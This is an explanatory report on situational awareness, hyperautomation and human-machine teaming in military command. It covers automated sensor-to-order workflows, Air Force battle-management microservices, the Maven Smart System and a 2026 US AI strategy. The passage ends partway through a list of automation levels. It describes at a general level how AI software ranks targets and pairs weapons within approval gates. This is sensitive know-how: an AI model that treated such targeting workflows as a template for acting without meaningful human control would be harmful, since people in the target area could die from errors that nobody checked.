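# Human-machine teaming, hyperautomation and situational awareness in military command

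## Command, situational awareness and hyperautomation explained

Command and control (C2) is the authority a commander holds over forces, and the people, procedures and systems through which the commander directs them. For most of history the systems were messengers, maps and later radios, and people did nearly all the work between receiving a report and issuing an order. Armed forces now give more of that work to software, which picks vehicles out of drone video, merges reports onto one map, drafts plans and passes its results to other software. The people who remain still need an accurate picture of events, and it is an open question whether the software makes that picture more or less accurate.

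The US Army lists command and control (C2) as one of its "warfighting functions", alongside intelligence, fires, movement and manoeuvre, protection and sustainment. In *Digits Collide. Commanders Decide. Command and Control in a Digitally Transformed Age*, the retired US Marine lieutenant general Groen (2024) ranks C2 above the others because leaders have depended on it to perceive a situation and win since the first organised armies.

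### From a report to an order

A headquarters turns information into orders. Its staff work in specialized cells, where they mostly read, check, calculate and pass on information.

At 2:10 a.m., a drone over a river sends back video of a dozen vehicles parked under trees. Its operator reports their number and position to the division's intelligence cell. An analyst notices that several trucks carry long folded sections, compares the report with radio intercepts from the same area, and concludes that this is a bridging company, so the enemy probably means to cross before dawn. The operations cell uses this judgement to work out courses of action, the military term for complete options with forces, routes and timing. The division could hit the trucks with rockets now, move a reserve battalion to cover the crossing, or keep watching in the hope of finding the larger force behind them. The fires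 cell checks which launchers are in range and how many rockets they have left. Other officers check for friendly patrols, civilians and aircraft in the way, and a lawyer may review the strike. The commander chooses the rockets, the staff write the order, a battery fires, and the drone stays overhead to record the damage.

The kill chain is the military term for the steps in attacking a target. The usual American version has six: find, fix (establish the exact location), track, target (choose a weapon and get authority to use it), engage and assess. Much of a headquarters' work lies outside the kill chain. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how ammunition reaches artillery units and how a joint force assigns aircraft to missions through its air tasking cycle. It argues that decision-support systems, software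 that informs or recommends decisions formally made by a person, could run both processes faster and with fewer people without loss of quality.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described the same kind of work from the decision-maker's point of view. In his loop, a person observes, orients, decides and acts, and the action changes what there is to observe next. In the river case, the video is the observation, and the orientation is the analyst's conclusion that trucks with folded sections mean a crossing. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, which depends on training, experience and expectation and also steers what a person looks at. If a headquarters has the wrong orientation, going through the loop faster leads it to make mistakes sooner. Speed is still part of Boyd's argument, and people often cite him for the claim that the faster side wins because the slower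 side keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.

Speed is nevertheless the main military reason for automating. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds that the pace of war is forcing armies to remove people from some steps between sensor and weapon, or lose to an opponent who has done so. It also expects most leaders to find a strike without human review "anathema", and commanders to have trouble trusting a machine with many targeting decisions in near real time. This pressure and this reluctance can coexist, which is why most of the argument about automated command concerns particular steps rather than the whole chain.

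### Situational awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave situational awareness its most widely used definition in 1988. Its three levels are perception (taking in the relevant elements of a situation), comprehension (understanding what they mean) and projection (foreseeing their state in the near future). An older study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, applied this definition to soldiers. It stressed that awareness includes working out which information matters to one's own goals, so a soldier who has read every message on the screen may still lack it.

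Military history has failures at each level. A failure of perception occurred off Savo Island in the Solomons on the night of 8 August 1942, when two American destroyers with radar were guarding the approach to an Allied fleet. A Japanese cruiser force steamed past one of them at close range. Nobody aboard the destroyer saw the Japanese ships, although Japanese lookouts saw the destroyer. The Japanese force went on to sink four Allied heavy cruisers.

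At Pearl Harbor eight months earlier, American forces had perceived the approaching aircraft but misinterpreted what they were. Two privates at the Opana radar station detected a large formation well out to sea and reported it by telephone. The officer who took the call knew that a flight of American bombers was due from California, assumed the formation was those bombers, and told the privates not to worry about it.

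Korea in November 1950 is the nearest of these cases to a failure of projection. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters knew that Chinese troops had crossed into Korea, because United Nations forces had already fought them and taken prisoners. It still expected China to hold back from a full offensive, and pushed north until the offensive came. The headquarters had also badly underestimated how many Chinese troops were there, so this case, like most real cases, isn't purely a failure of projection. An error in perception usually leads to errors in comprehension and projection, and a firm expectation about the future can make people stop looking for what they don't expect.

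### How researchers measure it

The standard method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first interview experienced operators to establish what someone in that job needs to know, then write questions at all three levels. Participants then do the job in a simulator. The simulation freezes at a moment they cannot predict, the screens go blank, and they answer some of the questions from memory before the exercise resumes. Researchers check their answers against the simulator's record.

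An air-defence operator, for example, might have to mark the position of every aircraft on an empty map, state which ones are hostile, and name those that will come within missile range in the next two minutes. An operator who places eleven of twelve aircraft correctly but names only three of the seven about to come into range is good at perception but poor at projection. A mission score could hide this weakness, because operators sometimes succeed with a poor picture of the situation or fail with a good one.

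Critics' main objections to the method are that stopping a task may disturb it and that blanking the screen partly tests memory, when a competent operator may sensibly leave some details on the display and look them up as needed. Endsley's own early experiments found that participants could still answer several minutes into a freeze and that the freezes did not measurably affect their performance. Other researchers prefer to leave the display on, ask one question at a time during the task, and record how long the answer takes. This avoids the memory problem, but it adds work, and a question can alert the operator to something they had missed.

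The cheaper alternative is to ask people how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), collects ratings of the demand on a person's attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), and combines them as

SA = U − (D − S).

SART needs no simulator and works after a live exercise. Its basic weakness is that operators cannot report what they failed to notice, such as an aircraft. The outcome also influences ratings given afterwards. When Endsley and colleagues compared SART with SAGAT in the late 1990s, SART scores correlated with participants' confidence but had little relation to their SAGAT scores.

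The formula can also mislead in studies of automation, because the score rises when demand falls, even if understanding stays the same. An operator who rates understanding at 4, demand at 6 and supply at 5 scores 3. If software then takes over half the job and demand falls to 2, the score rises to 7, although the operator knows no more than before. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because a person who is confident in a wrong picture will act on it, but they are poor evidence that a new system keeps people informed.

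Neither method transfers well to war, because nobody can freeze a battle and often nobody knows its true state until much later. Evidence about awareness in real operations therefore comes mostly from inquiries, logs and interviews. These are more useful for explaining a disaster than for estimating how often people misread the situation without serious consequences.

### One person's picture and a team's

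No one in a headquarters needs to know everything. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts Endsley's definition of team awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. Under this definition, a team falls short if the person who needs a fact lacks it, even if someone else in the room has it. For example, if the intelligence cell at the river knows about the bridging trucks but the fires cell doesn't know that a friendly patrol is beside the trucks, the strike will kill the patrol, even though the average level of knowledge may be high.

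Something similar happened over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. One controller in the radar aircraft overseeing the area had been in contact with the helicopters, and another was handling the fighters. Nobody in the radar aircraft told the fighter pilots whose helicopters were below them.

Endsley distinguishes team awareness from shared awareness, which is the degree to which people have the same picture of the things they both need to know. A shared picture can still be wrong. If every cell uses the same automatically generated map, and the map shows a friendly unit in the wrong place, the whole staff will have the same wrong position for that unit.

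### Where "hyperautomation" comes from

The term "hyperautomation" comes from business consulting. Gartner (2019), a research and advisory firm, put it first on its list of technology trends for 2020 and defined it as the combination of machine learning, packaged software and automation tools "to deliver work". The trend grew out of robotic process automation, in which software imitates an office worker's clicks and typing, but Gartner stated explicitly that this alone did not count as hyperautomation. Hyperautomation required several tools used together, and it covered the whole process of finding work to automate, then designing, monitoring and reassessing the automation.

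Gartner (2021) widened the ambition of hyperautomation to automating "as many processes as possible" and described firms moving from loosely coupled tools to a more connected strategy. It forecast a market of $596.6 billion for 2022, but only about $30 billion of that was for the general-purpose automation tools that gave the trend its name. The rest was for other software that Gartner counted as enabling hyperautomation, such as supply-chain and customer-management systems. The term has always been partly a sales category, and the large figures attached to it are a poor measure of how much work any organisation has automated.

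In a headquarters, hyperautomation means connected automated steps, where the output of one starts the next, rather than a single automated tool. The term is useful because "automation" can mean either. It is not established in military doctrine, so a staff officer may well not know it.

In the river case, a stand-alone image classifier marks the twelve vehicles on the video, and an analyst reads the result and carries on as before. In a connected chain, the classifier's detection triggers a search of the intercept database. A second program combines the detection with the intercepts and labels the vehicles a bridging company, a third matches them to launchers in range, and a fourth drafts three courses of action and ranks them. The commander sees a recommendation at an approval gate, a point where a person must decide before the next step runs. The individual programs might be no more capable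 than the stand-alone classifier, but the chain removes the handovers in which one person read another's work.

Those handovers are slow, and tired staff mistype grid references, so removing the handovers can reduce both delay and errors. But handovers are also when staff learn what is going on and when someone may object that the trucks look like a civilian road crew. TechTarget, a technology publisher, describes hyperautomation as a balance between replacing manual effort and redesigning a process so that some steps disappear. Removing steps can be riskier in a headquarters than in most offices, because a step that looks redundant may be a check.

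### Teaming and integration

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and software share a task and each depends on what the other does. This mutual dependence separates it from ordinary tool use. The National Academies point out that an infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of these is a teammate, because none has a role of its own to coordinate with the soldier's. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about artillery in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*. A gunner can predict what a howitzer will do, and the howitzer produces no information of its own that the gunner must take into account. A drone that classifies targets produces information that changes what the operator does next, and the operator's instructions limit what the drone does.

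The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" misleads users about what software can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that make clear that the person is in charge. The National Academies committee conceded that current AI systems fall well short of a good teammate, but kept the metaphor because it directs designers' attention to coordination and mutual back-up, because militaries have long worked with dogs and other animals, and because calling something a team member does not give it equal authority. Shneiderman's objection seems stronger when users are new to a system and take its name at face value, but the committee's case is good for designers, who have to decide what the software should tell people and when.

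Writers also disagree about what the term covers. Kaushal and colleagues reserve "teaming" mainly for tasks in physical space and call shared mental work, such as planning, "human-machine collaboration". The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) recommends that the Pentagon extend teaming to software with no physical form, including decision support. The wider sense suits a headquarters, where machines contribute almost entirely through software, and people have used it that way for some time. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) sketched an uncrewed headquarters whose AI agents would each work with a counterpart in a human-staffed one, while people kept the key final decisions. The aim was to make the human headquarters smaller and reduce its staff's workload and exposure to danger.

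The US Army usually uses "human-machine integration" more specifically than "human-machine teaming", to mean fighting units that combine soldiers with robots. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, quoted in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023), said the Army had already done human-machine teaming with drones, ground vehicles and bomb-disposal robots. Integration would apply to whole formations, he said, because the Army fights as formations and not as individual systems.

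*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes an experimental platoon of 18 infantry soldiers, with a four-person headquarters, a five-person air section with reconnaissance and armed drones, and a nine-person ground section with armed robotic vehicles and robot dogs. The robots went ahead to meet the enemy first, but soldiers in the rifle platoon behind often opened fire before the robots had drawn the enemy's attention. Another difficulty is the number of operators needed per robot. In August 2025 Rasch told Breaking Defense (*Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative*, 2025) that he wanted one operator to control four robots, not four operators to control one.

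This effort has since grown. Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*, reported that the Army set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026, with early work on autonomous artillery, watercraft, reconnaissance and obstacle-breaching units. Its leaders speak of autonomy across all warfighting functions, which would include C2, but the formations they have named so far are for fighting, moving and watching. Research papers use these terms more loosely. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) applies "human-machine integration" to command work itself, and describes a machine-centred extreme in which intelligent systems replace many of the commander's staff.

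### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves. The rocket strike at the river fits this description if the launcher waits for the commander's approval. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as when a sailor supervises a ship's defensive gun as it fires at incoming missiles. With people out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. Naval mines have worked this way for more than a century. Kaushal and colleagues similarly describe fully autonomous systems as ones that make decisions with no human intervention after people design and start them.

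These positions apply to individual steps, so one workflow can contain all of them. Software may sort incoming video with nobody watching, update the shared map while an analyst watches, and wait for the commander's approval before a strike. Saying that a headquarters "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without naming the step. The steps that have a human in the loop can also change over time. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said in October 2026 that US Army Cyber Command was constantly refining its human oversight of AI, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

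American policy doesn't require a person in the loop for every use of force. The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the National Academies explain as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, without real-time control of it. Human-factors researchers use a confusingly similar phrase, the "out-of-the-loop problem", to mean that people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over from automation they had only been watching, and this can badly affect even someone who is formally on the loop.

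The National Academies report that a NATO working group concluded that a person needs five things to have meaningful control over a system: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. This standard is more demanding than just having a person in the loop. For example, a commander who must approve forty strikes in an hour has ninety seconds for each. If a proper check of the target takes ten minutes, the commander is in the loop for all forty strikes but has meaningful control over very few of them.

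## How an automated command workflow turns sensor data into orders

Headquarters differ in how they divide up the work of turning a sensor report into an order, but most automated designs have some version of the eight stages below.

| Stage | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Video, radar, intercepts, unit reports, stock levels | Converts everything to one format | A shared database | Units enter and correct their own data |
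| Detection and fusion | New sensor data, existing tracks | Finds objects and merges reports of the same object | Tracks with identity, position and error | An analyst confirms or corrects identities |
| Prioritising | Tracks, the commander's guidance | Ranks by importance and urgency | An ordered list | The commander sets the criteria and staff reorder the list |
| Matching forces to tasks | The list, available units and weapons | Compares what each unit could do about each item | Ranked pairings | Staff add limits missing from the data |
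| Generating courses of action | Pairings, terrain, timings | Adds supporting actions and a schedule | Several complete options | Planners edit or reject options |
| Approval | Options and their evidence | Sends each option to the right commander and logs the answer | A decision | The commander decides |
| Sending orders | The approved option | Fills in and transmits formatted messages | Orders | Receiving units confirm or object |
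| Assessing results | Sensor data from after the action | Compares before and after | Updated target status | An analyst judges the effect |

### From reports to tracks

Software can combine two reports only if both describe the world in the same terms. One unit's spreadsheet may list "trk" at a military grid reference, while a drone reports "truck" by latitude and longitude. A common data model, also called an ontology, defines the kinds of object (vehicle, unit, bridge, ammunition stock), the properties of each, and the links between them, such as "belongs to". Filling the model with data is harder than designing it. CSET concluded from its studies of ammunition supply and air tasking that data access is a bigger obstacle than software development, because much of the data sits in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit lays out in its own way.

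Image-recognition models search the video and give each object they detect a box, a label and a confidence score. Someone has to choose the score below which the system discards a detection. Raising this threshold keeps more tractors from being mapped as trucks, but it also leaves more real trucks off the map.

Fusion software then builds tracks. A track is a running estimate of one object's identity, position and movement, drawn from every report that the software attributes to that object. Suppose the drone over the river places the bridging trucks 4,000 metres along a road, with a typical error of 20 metres, and a radio direction-finder places a transmitter at 4,600 metres, with a typical error of 300. If the software treats these as one unit, it weights each report by the inverse of its squared error:

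x = (4,000/20² + 4,600/300²) ÷ (1/20² + 1/300²) ≈ 4,003 metres.

This is a good estimate if the transmitter is on one of the trucks. The gap of 600 metres is only twice the direction-finder's typical error, so many systems would accept the match. But if the radio belongs to an infantry company waiting to cross, the map shows one enemy unit where there are two, and the symbol on the road doesn't indicate any uncertainty. An analyst can undo the merge if the display still gives access to the original reports.

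### From tracks to a plan

People set the criteria for prioritising beforehand. A commander might put bridging equipment first and air defences second, and move up anything likely to leave within half an hour. The software applies these rules to every track, so guidance from the previous evening can determine what the staff look at by 2 a.m.

Matching is difficult because the best weapon for one target may be needed more for another. Suppose a rocket battery has a 90% chance of destroying the bridging trucks and an 80% chance of destroying an air-defence radar, while a gun battery has an 80% chance against the trucks but only 20% against the radar. If the rockets fire at the trucks and the guns at the radar, the expected number of targets destroyed is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Swapping the targets gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. An officer can work this out by hand for two batteries, but there are about 8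 × 10⁴⁷ ways to pair forty batteries with forty targets. Optimisation software can find the best pairing without trying them all.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is developing, but has not yet fielded, an assistant called Air RAID. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare*, the laboratory wants it to rank threats and recommend weapon-target pairings in battles with thousands of friendly units, threats and targets.

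A pairing needs supporting actions to become a plan. Before the rockets fire, the friendly patrol must move back, aircraft must leave the rockets' path, and a drone must be in place to record the damage. Course-of-action software adds these actions, puts them in order, and does the same for the alternatives.

### From approval to assessment

Who can approve a course of action depends on what it contains. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber attack and must package such options for a general. A plan that combines rockets with jamming from a satellite may therefore need approval from two commanders, and the software needs an accurate record of who holds which authority.

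Once a decision is approved, the software converts it into messages in the format that each unit's equipment accepts. CSET lists this as one of the basic functions of an AI decision-support system, along with direct connections to older systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates. The battery that receives the order can still object, for example if it has just fired its last rockets and the database is ten minutes out of date.

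Assessment feeds back into the priority list. If the software wrongly marks the trucks as destroyed, they drop off the list and the crossing goes ahead. If it wrongly marks them as intact, it may recommend a second strike on wreckage. Overhead video often shows that something burned without showing whether it still works, so analysts also wait for other signs, such as radio silence.

### Which software does which job

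Few of these stages need a language model. Image-recognition models label what is in an image. Optimisation software chooses among options within explicit limits, such as range and ammunition, and can usually reproduce its answer from the same data and settings. Language models are useful for working with text. They can summarise intelligence reports, extract places and times from a chat log, or turn a plan into a readable order. They can also write a fluent plan around a wrong number, so a careful design uses conventional software to calculate distances and firing times.

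An AI agent usually combines a language model with other tools. Asked for ways to stop the crossing before 4 a.m., an agent might search the intercept database, run the optimiser, find that no battery is in range, look up how long a battery would need to move, and run the optimiser again. A fixed workflow would have stopped after finding no battery in range. The agent is more flexible, but it may take a different route each time, which makes it harder to test in advance and harder for an officer to follow afterwards.

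An orchestrator is software that passes data and tasks between these tools. In Federal News Network's *Back office, front line*, Chris Radich of UiPath, a company that sells automation software, proposed one for the Pentagon's offices. In his design, agents interpret policy and context, conventional automation carries out the repeatable steps on older systems, people still make the decisions, and the system logs every action. Radich has a product to sell, but his design does limit agents, the least predictable software, to the work that needs them.

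### The Air Force's Transformational Model

The US Air Force has published an unusually detailed breakdown of command work. In a request to industry, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *USAF posts TM-BM RFI*, it complained that existing diagrams showed battle management as "opaque activities" with little internal structure. Without more detail, engineers cannot automate battle management or measure whether a new tool improves it.

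Col. Jonathan Zall led work on a replacement, the 2022 Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, it divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each describing one choice a person makes and the information it requires. They fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. The "13-step" model that officials often mention is the battle-management part. A speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024) said the team had also worked out what information each command post must pass to the next, whatever aircraft or equipment is involved.

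The Air Force has experimented most publicly with three of the 13 subfunctions. "Perceive actionable entity" means deciding whether an object of interest should become a target. "Match effectors" means finding the units or weapons that could deal with it, and "generate battle courses of action" means building the plan.

An Air Force solicitation reposted by BidNet Direct specifies the output of "match effectors" as a partially ordered set, so the software ranks one option above another only where the comparison is clear. Suppose the rockets could hit the bridging trucks in 6 minutes with a 90% chance of success, the guns in 9 minutes with 80%, and an aircraft in 25 minutes with 97%. The software would rank the rockets above the guns because they are faster and more likely to succeed. It would not rank the rockets against the aircraft, because the rockets are faster but the aircraft is more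 likely to succeed.

A single score would hide this. If the software deducts 0.2 points for each minute of delay, the aircraft wins by 92.0 to 88.8, but if it deducts 0.5 points, the rockets win by 87.0 to 84.5. Whoever chose the deduction has made part of the commander's decision in advance, perhaps without knowing it. A partial order leaves that choice to the commander, but the list then has no clear winner. Under the solicitation, the software should also show uncertainties, gaps and conflicts in its matches.

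"Generate battle courses of action" starts from one such match. A companion solicitation on BidNet Direct calls for software that works out which other effects must support the main one, then builds a web of events covering every participant until it reaches its position after the action. The Air Force expected more options than people could analyse by hand and suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join several events. A planner could then see that the strike depends on the jamming, the patrol's withdrawal and the drone's arrival together.

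According to both solicitations, the Air Force wanted to learn how many opportunities to decide the team caught or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in the answer. Neither lists what the operator understood. Confidence is a poor substitute for a measure of understanding, for the same reason that self-ratings are a poor measure of situational awareness.

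Zall's descriptions of the finished system suggest that this omission matters. In Brown's *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, Zall presented the model as a way to identify which tasks suit machines, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need moral judgement. But he also told DefenseScoop that the services would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent" to the operator, meaning out of sight, and would offer a rich set of options. An operator who sees only the final options cannot tell which others an earlier step discarded, or why.

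### How the orchestrator joins the tools

The Air Force plans to have a separate small program, or microservice, for each subfunction, and it tests them in two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools while company developers watch. The developers then write software for the one decision being tested and revise it as the battle managers try it in similar scenarios.

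A May 2026 event called MASH joined three of these decisions into one workflow. Six company teams and the host squadron's engineers built the tools, and each simulation used three microservices from different teams. The first identified and categorised objects, the second matched forces to them, and the third generated courses of action. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an orchestrator from AFRL carried data between the microservices, along with the ontologies and metadata that define what the data mean.

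AFRL (2026) required companies at its next event, in July, to connect to the orchestrator through a REST API, a standard way for programs to exchange requests and data over a network. In outline, the orchestrator sends sensor data to the first tool in an agreed format, receives a list of objects, and sends that list to the second tool with a request for matches. The tools don't need to communicate directly, so the Air Force can replace one without rebuilding the others. The July event covered another function, "posture and sustain assets", which means deciding where to place forces and how to keep them ready. AFRL offered each company at most $36,000, which is small for military software.

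The government owns the orchestrator. Kevin McFarland, an AFRL project manager, said this frees the Air Force from any single company's closed system (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Owning the orchestrator also lets the government put logs and approval gates where no supplier controls them.

Tools that share a data format can still interpret the data differently. If one company's tool gives a score of 0.8 to objects that turn out to be targets 60% of the time, and the next tool treats that score as an 80% probability, the orchestrator will pass the data along correctly but the plan will rest on a wrong number. Missing data can also lead to bad plans, because a tool may not account for a factor such as weather that a human planner would consider without being told. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some tools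 had produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables.

These tools remain experimental. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports Ohlund's statement that none of the six tools in an autumn 2025 event was ready for operational use. The developers of the best one had reworked every spreadsheet and translated every narrative in the briefing material so that their software could read it. In a war, a headquarters would need someone to do that continuously.

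### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is in daily use, and on a much larger scale. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to run image-recognition models on drone video, because its analysts could not watch all of it. Google worked on the project until employee protests led it to let the contract lapse, and other companies continued the work. By 2022 the Pentagon was dividing the project among its agencies, but Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the process was stuck in Congress. The image-recognition work went mainly to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

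The data-analysis company Palantir developed the Smart System, the broader software around those models. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and CSET notes that the test did not go especially well. Operators and software engineers kept revising the system together, and within two years it was central to the corps's targeting, with a far smaller staff than the same work had needed in Iraq.

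The software combines several kinds of data on a map for its users. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among the software's sources. In Palantir's public demonstrations, a user can turn a detection on the map into a target, which then appears as a card on a board. Each column of the board is a stage of the workflow, and staff move the card along as they check the target, pair it with a weapon, carry out the strike and assess the damage. An officer can see at a glance which stage each target has reached, although a card contains much less information about a target than the file behind it.

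Maven automates much of the collection, detection, fusion and passing of work between cells, and it can recommend weapons for targets. American officials say people decide whether to strike. Terrill reports that, according to officials, the system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and other work.

The war with Iran greatly increased the use of Maven. Officials told reporters that they had used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The figures are good evidence that the software can support work at this pace. They don't show how many of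 the targets the staff had identified correctly, or how many American forces would have struck without Maven.

The system had 20,000 users in 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. By early 2026 every combatant command (the American headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber) had licences, and the Pentagon has been extending the system to the National Guard Bureau. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its operations.

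Until October 2026, the Marine Corps gave only selected commands access to the Maven Smart System, and on only one secret-level network. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a new licence, effective 1 October, lets every command and the reserves apply for accounts on any network they may use. However, access is a poor guide to how many Marines use the system. The Marine Corps counted about 5,500 Marines on it in the month before an August training summit.

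Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to Stanley, quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The Marine Corps replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. The Pentagon now uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting too, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. Using one system spares staff from copying data between programs, but they lose more at once if Maven fails, and have fewer independent displays to check it against.

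In October 2026, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin described Maven in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military drives its intelligent transformation with the Maven system"), an article from the Chinese military's newspaper. They credit Maven with automated damage assessment and planning of repeat strikes in Iran, though they cite only unnamed foreign media for its combat record. They also say that it is less accurate under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, that it concentrates classified data in one place, and that it produces more output than a commander can absorb. They write for a rival army and have reasons to look for faults, but none of these weaknesses is unique to Maven, and a Chinese opponent would use jamming and camouflage against it.

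### What the January 2026 strategy orders

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy aims for an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Commands are to rebuild each workflow as they would have designed it if current AI had existed at the time, since adding AI to existing workflows does not meet the "AI-first" standard.

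Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting projects", applies this to command. It is meant to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers nearly every stage in the table above. Two other projects are Enterprise Agents, which does the same for office work, and Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Each project has a single accountable leader, reports progress every month, and had six months to give its first demonstration to users.

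Several other orders concern data sharing, system interfaces and model updates. The military departments had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data and system interfaces, and any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. New systems must have modular interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect to them without the original contractor's help. AFRL's orchestrator is based on the same principle. AI suppliers must be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. The model in a headquarters' workflow could therefore change several times a year, and staff would have to learn the somewhat different errors each new model makes.

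Hegseth's stated reason is that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment". A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Funding is to depend mainly on a system's usage and its effect on missions. The public text does not mention approval gates or human judgement over force. It does not repeal the 2012 policy on appropriate human judgement or its later revision, but it requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

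Defense One (2026) found that the new strategy had much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models, but judged the new one far more specific about how to do it. The order is evidence of intent, and Agent Network in particular was a programme of development and experiment, not a fielded capability. In November the department renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

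### The US Army, Ukraine and China

For decades the US Army bought separate programs for artillery, intelligence, logistics and the commander's map, each with its own database. Its new system, Next Generation Command and Control, has four layers, which, from bottom to top, are communications links, computing, shared data and applications. In principle an artillery application and a supply application read the same record of a battery's ammunition, so nobody has to reconcile two figures. The Army began trying prototypes in 2025, with a team led by Anduril in the 4th Infantry Division and one led by Lockheed Martin in the 25th. Soldiers have used them in live-fire exercises, although an internal memo in September 2025 reported serious security weaknesses in an early version. In October 2026 the Army picked nine companies to build software for the system, so its final form is not yet settled.

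Ukraine's Delta has a longer combat record than either of the Army's prototypes. Volunteers and military engineers began it in the years after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. Soldiers use ordinary laptops, tablets and phones to view a shared map of enemy and friendly forces, built from drone video, satellite images, sensors and reports by troops and informants. Delta also carries live drone video and has tools for planning missions. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that image-recognition software linked to Delta was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Much of Delta's documented use is in the early stages of the workflow, where it collects and shares information, while people do most of the choosing and planning. Its value in this role suggests that a headquarters can gain a good deal from a common picture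 before it automates any decisions.

The evidence on China is much thinner. The People's Liberation Army has used an "integrated command platform" since the 2000s to share maps, messages and orders between its services, and CSET refers to Chinese experiments with strategic and tactical decision support. In 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University said that its system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. It estimated that human planners would need 48 hours for the same job. Researchers at a Chinese military college have built an "AI commander" that directs simulated forces in war games. These are laboratory results, and China has fought no major war since 1979, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this software Chinese headquarters use or how well it would work under attack.

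## Which command tasks are given to machines

Ukraine's Delta system collects and shares information but leaves most decisions to people. A warship's missile defences can detect a missile, choose an interceptor and launch it without human input. Both count as automated command, so designers need a more precise way to describe how much of a task the machine does, and a reason for choosing that level of automation.

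### Ten levels and four kinds of work

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed the tasks that people and machines each do better. They considered people better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at calculating and repeating the same action. Such a list assigns each task entirely to either people or machines.

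Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, described the ground in between in 1978. They were studying undersea vehicles, whose operators often work over slow links and cannot steer every movement. In the form that later researchers use, their scale runs as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
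4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
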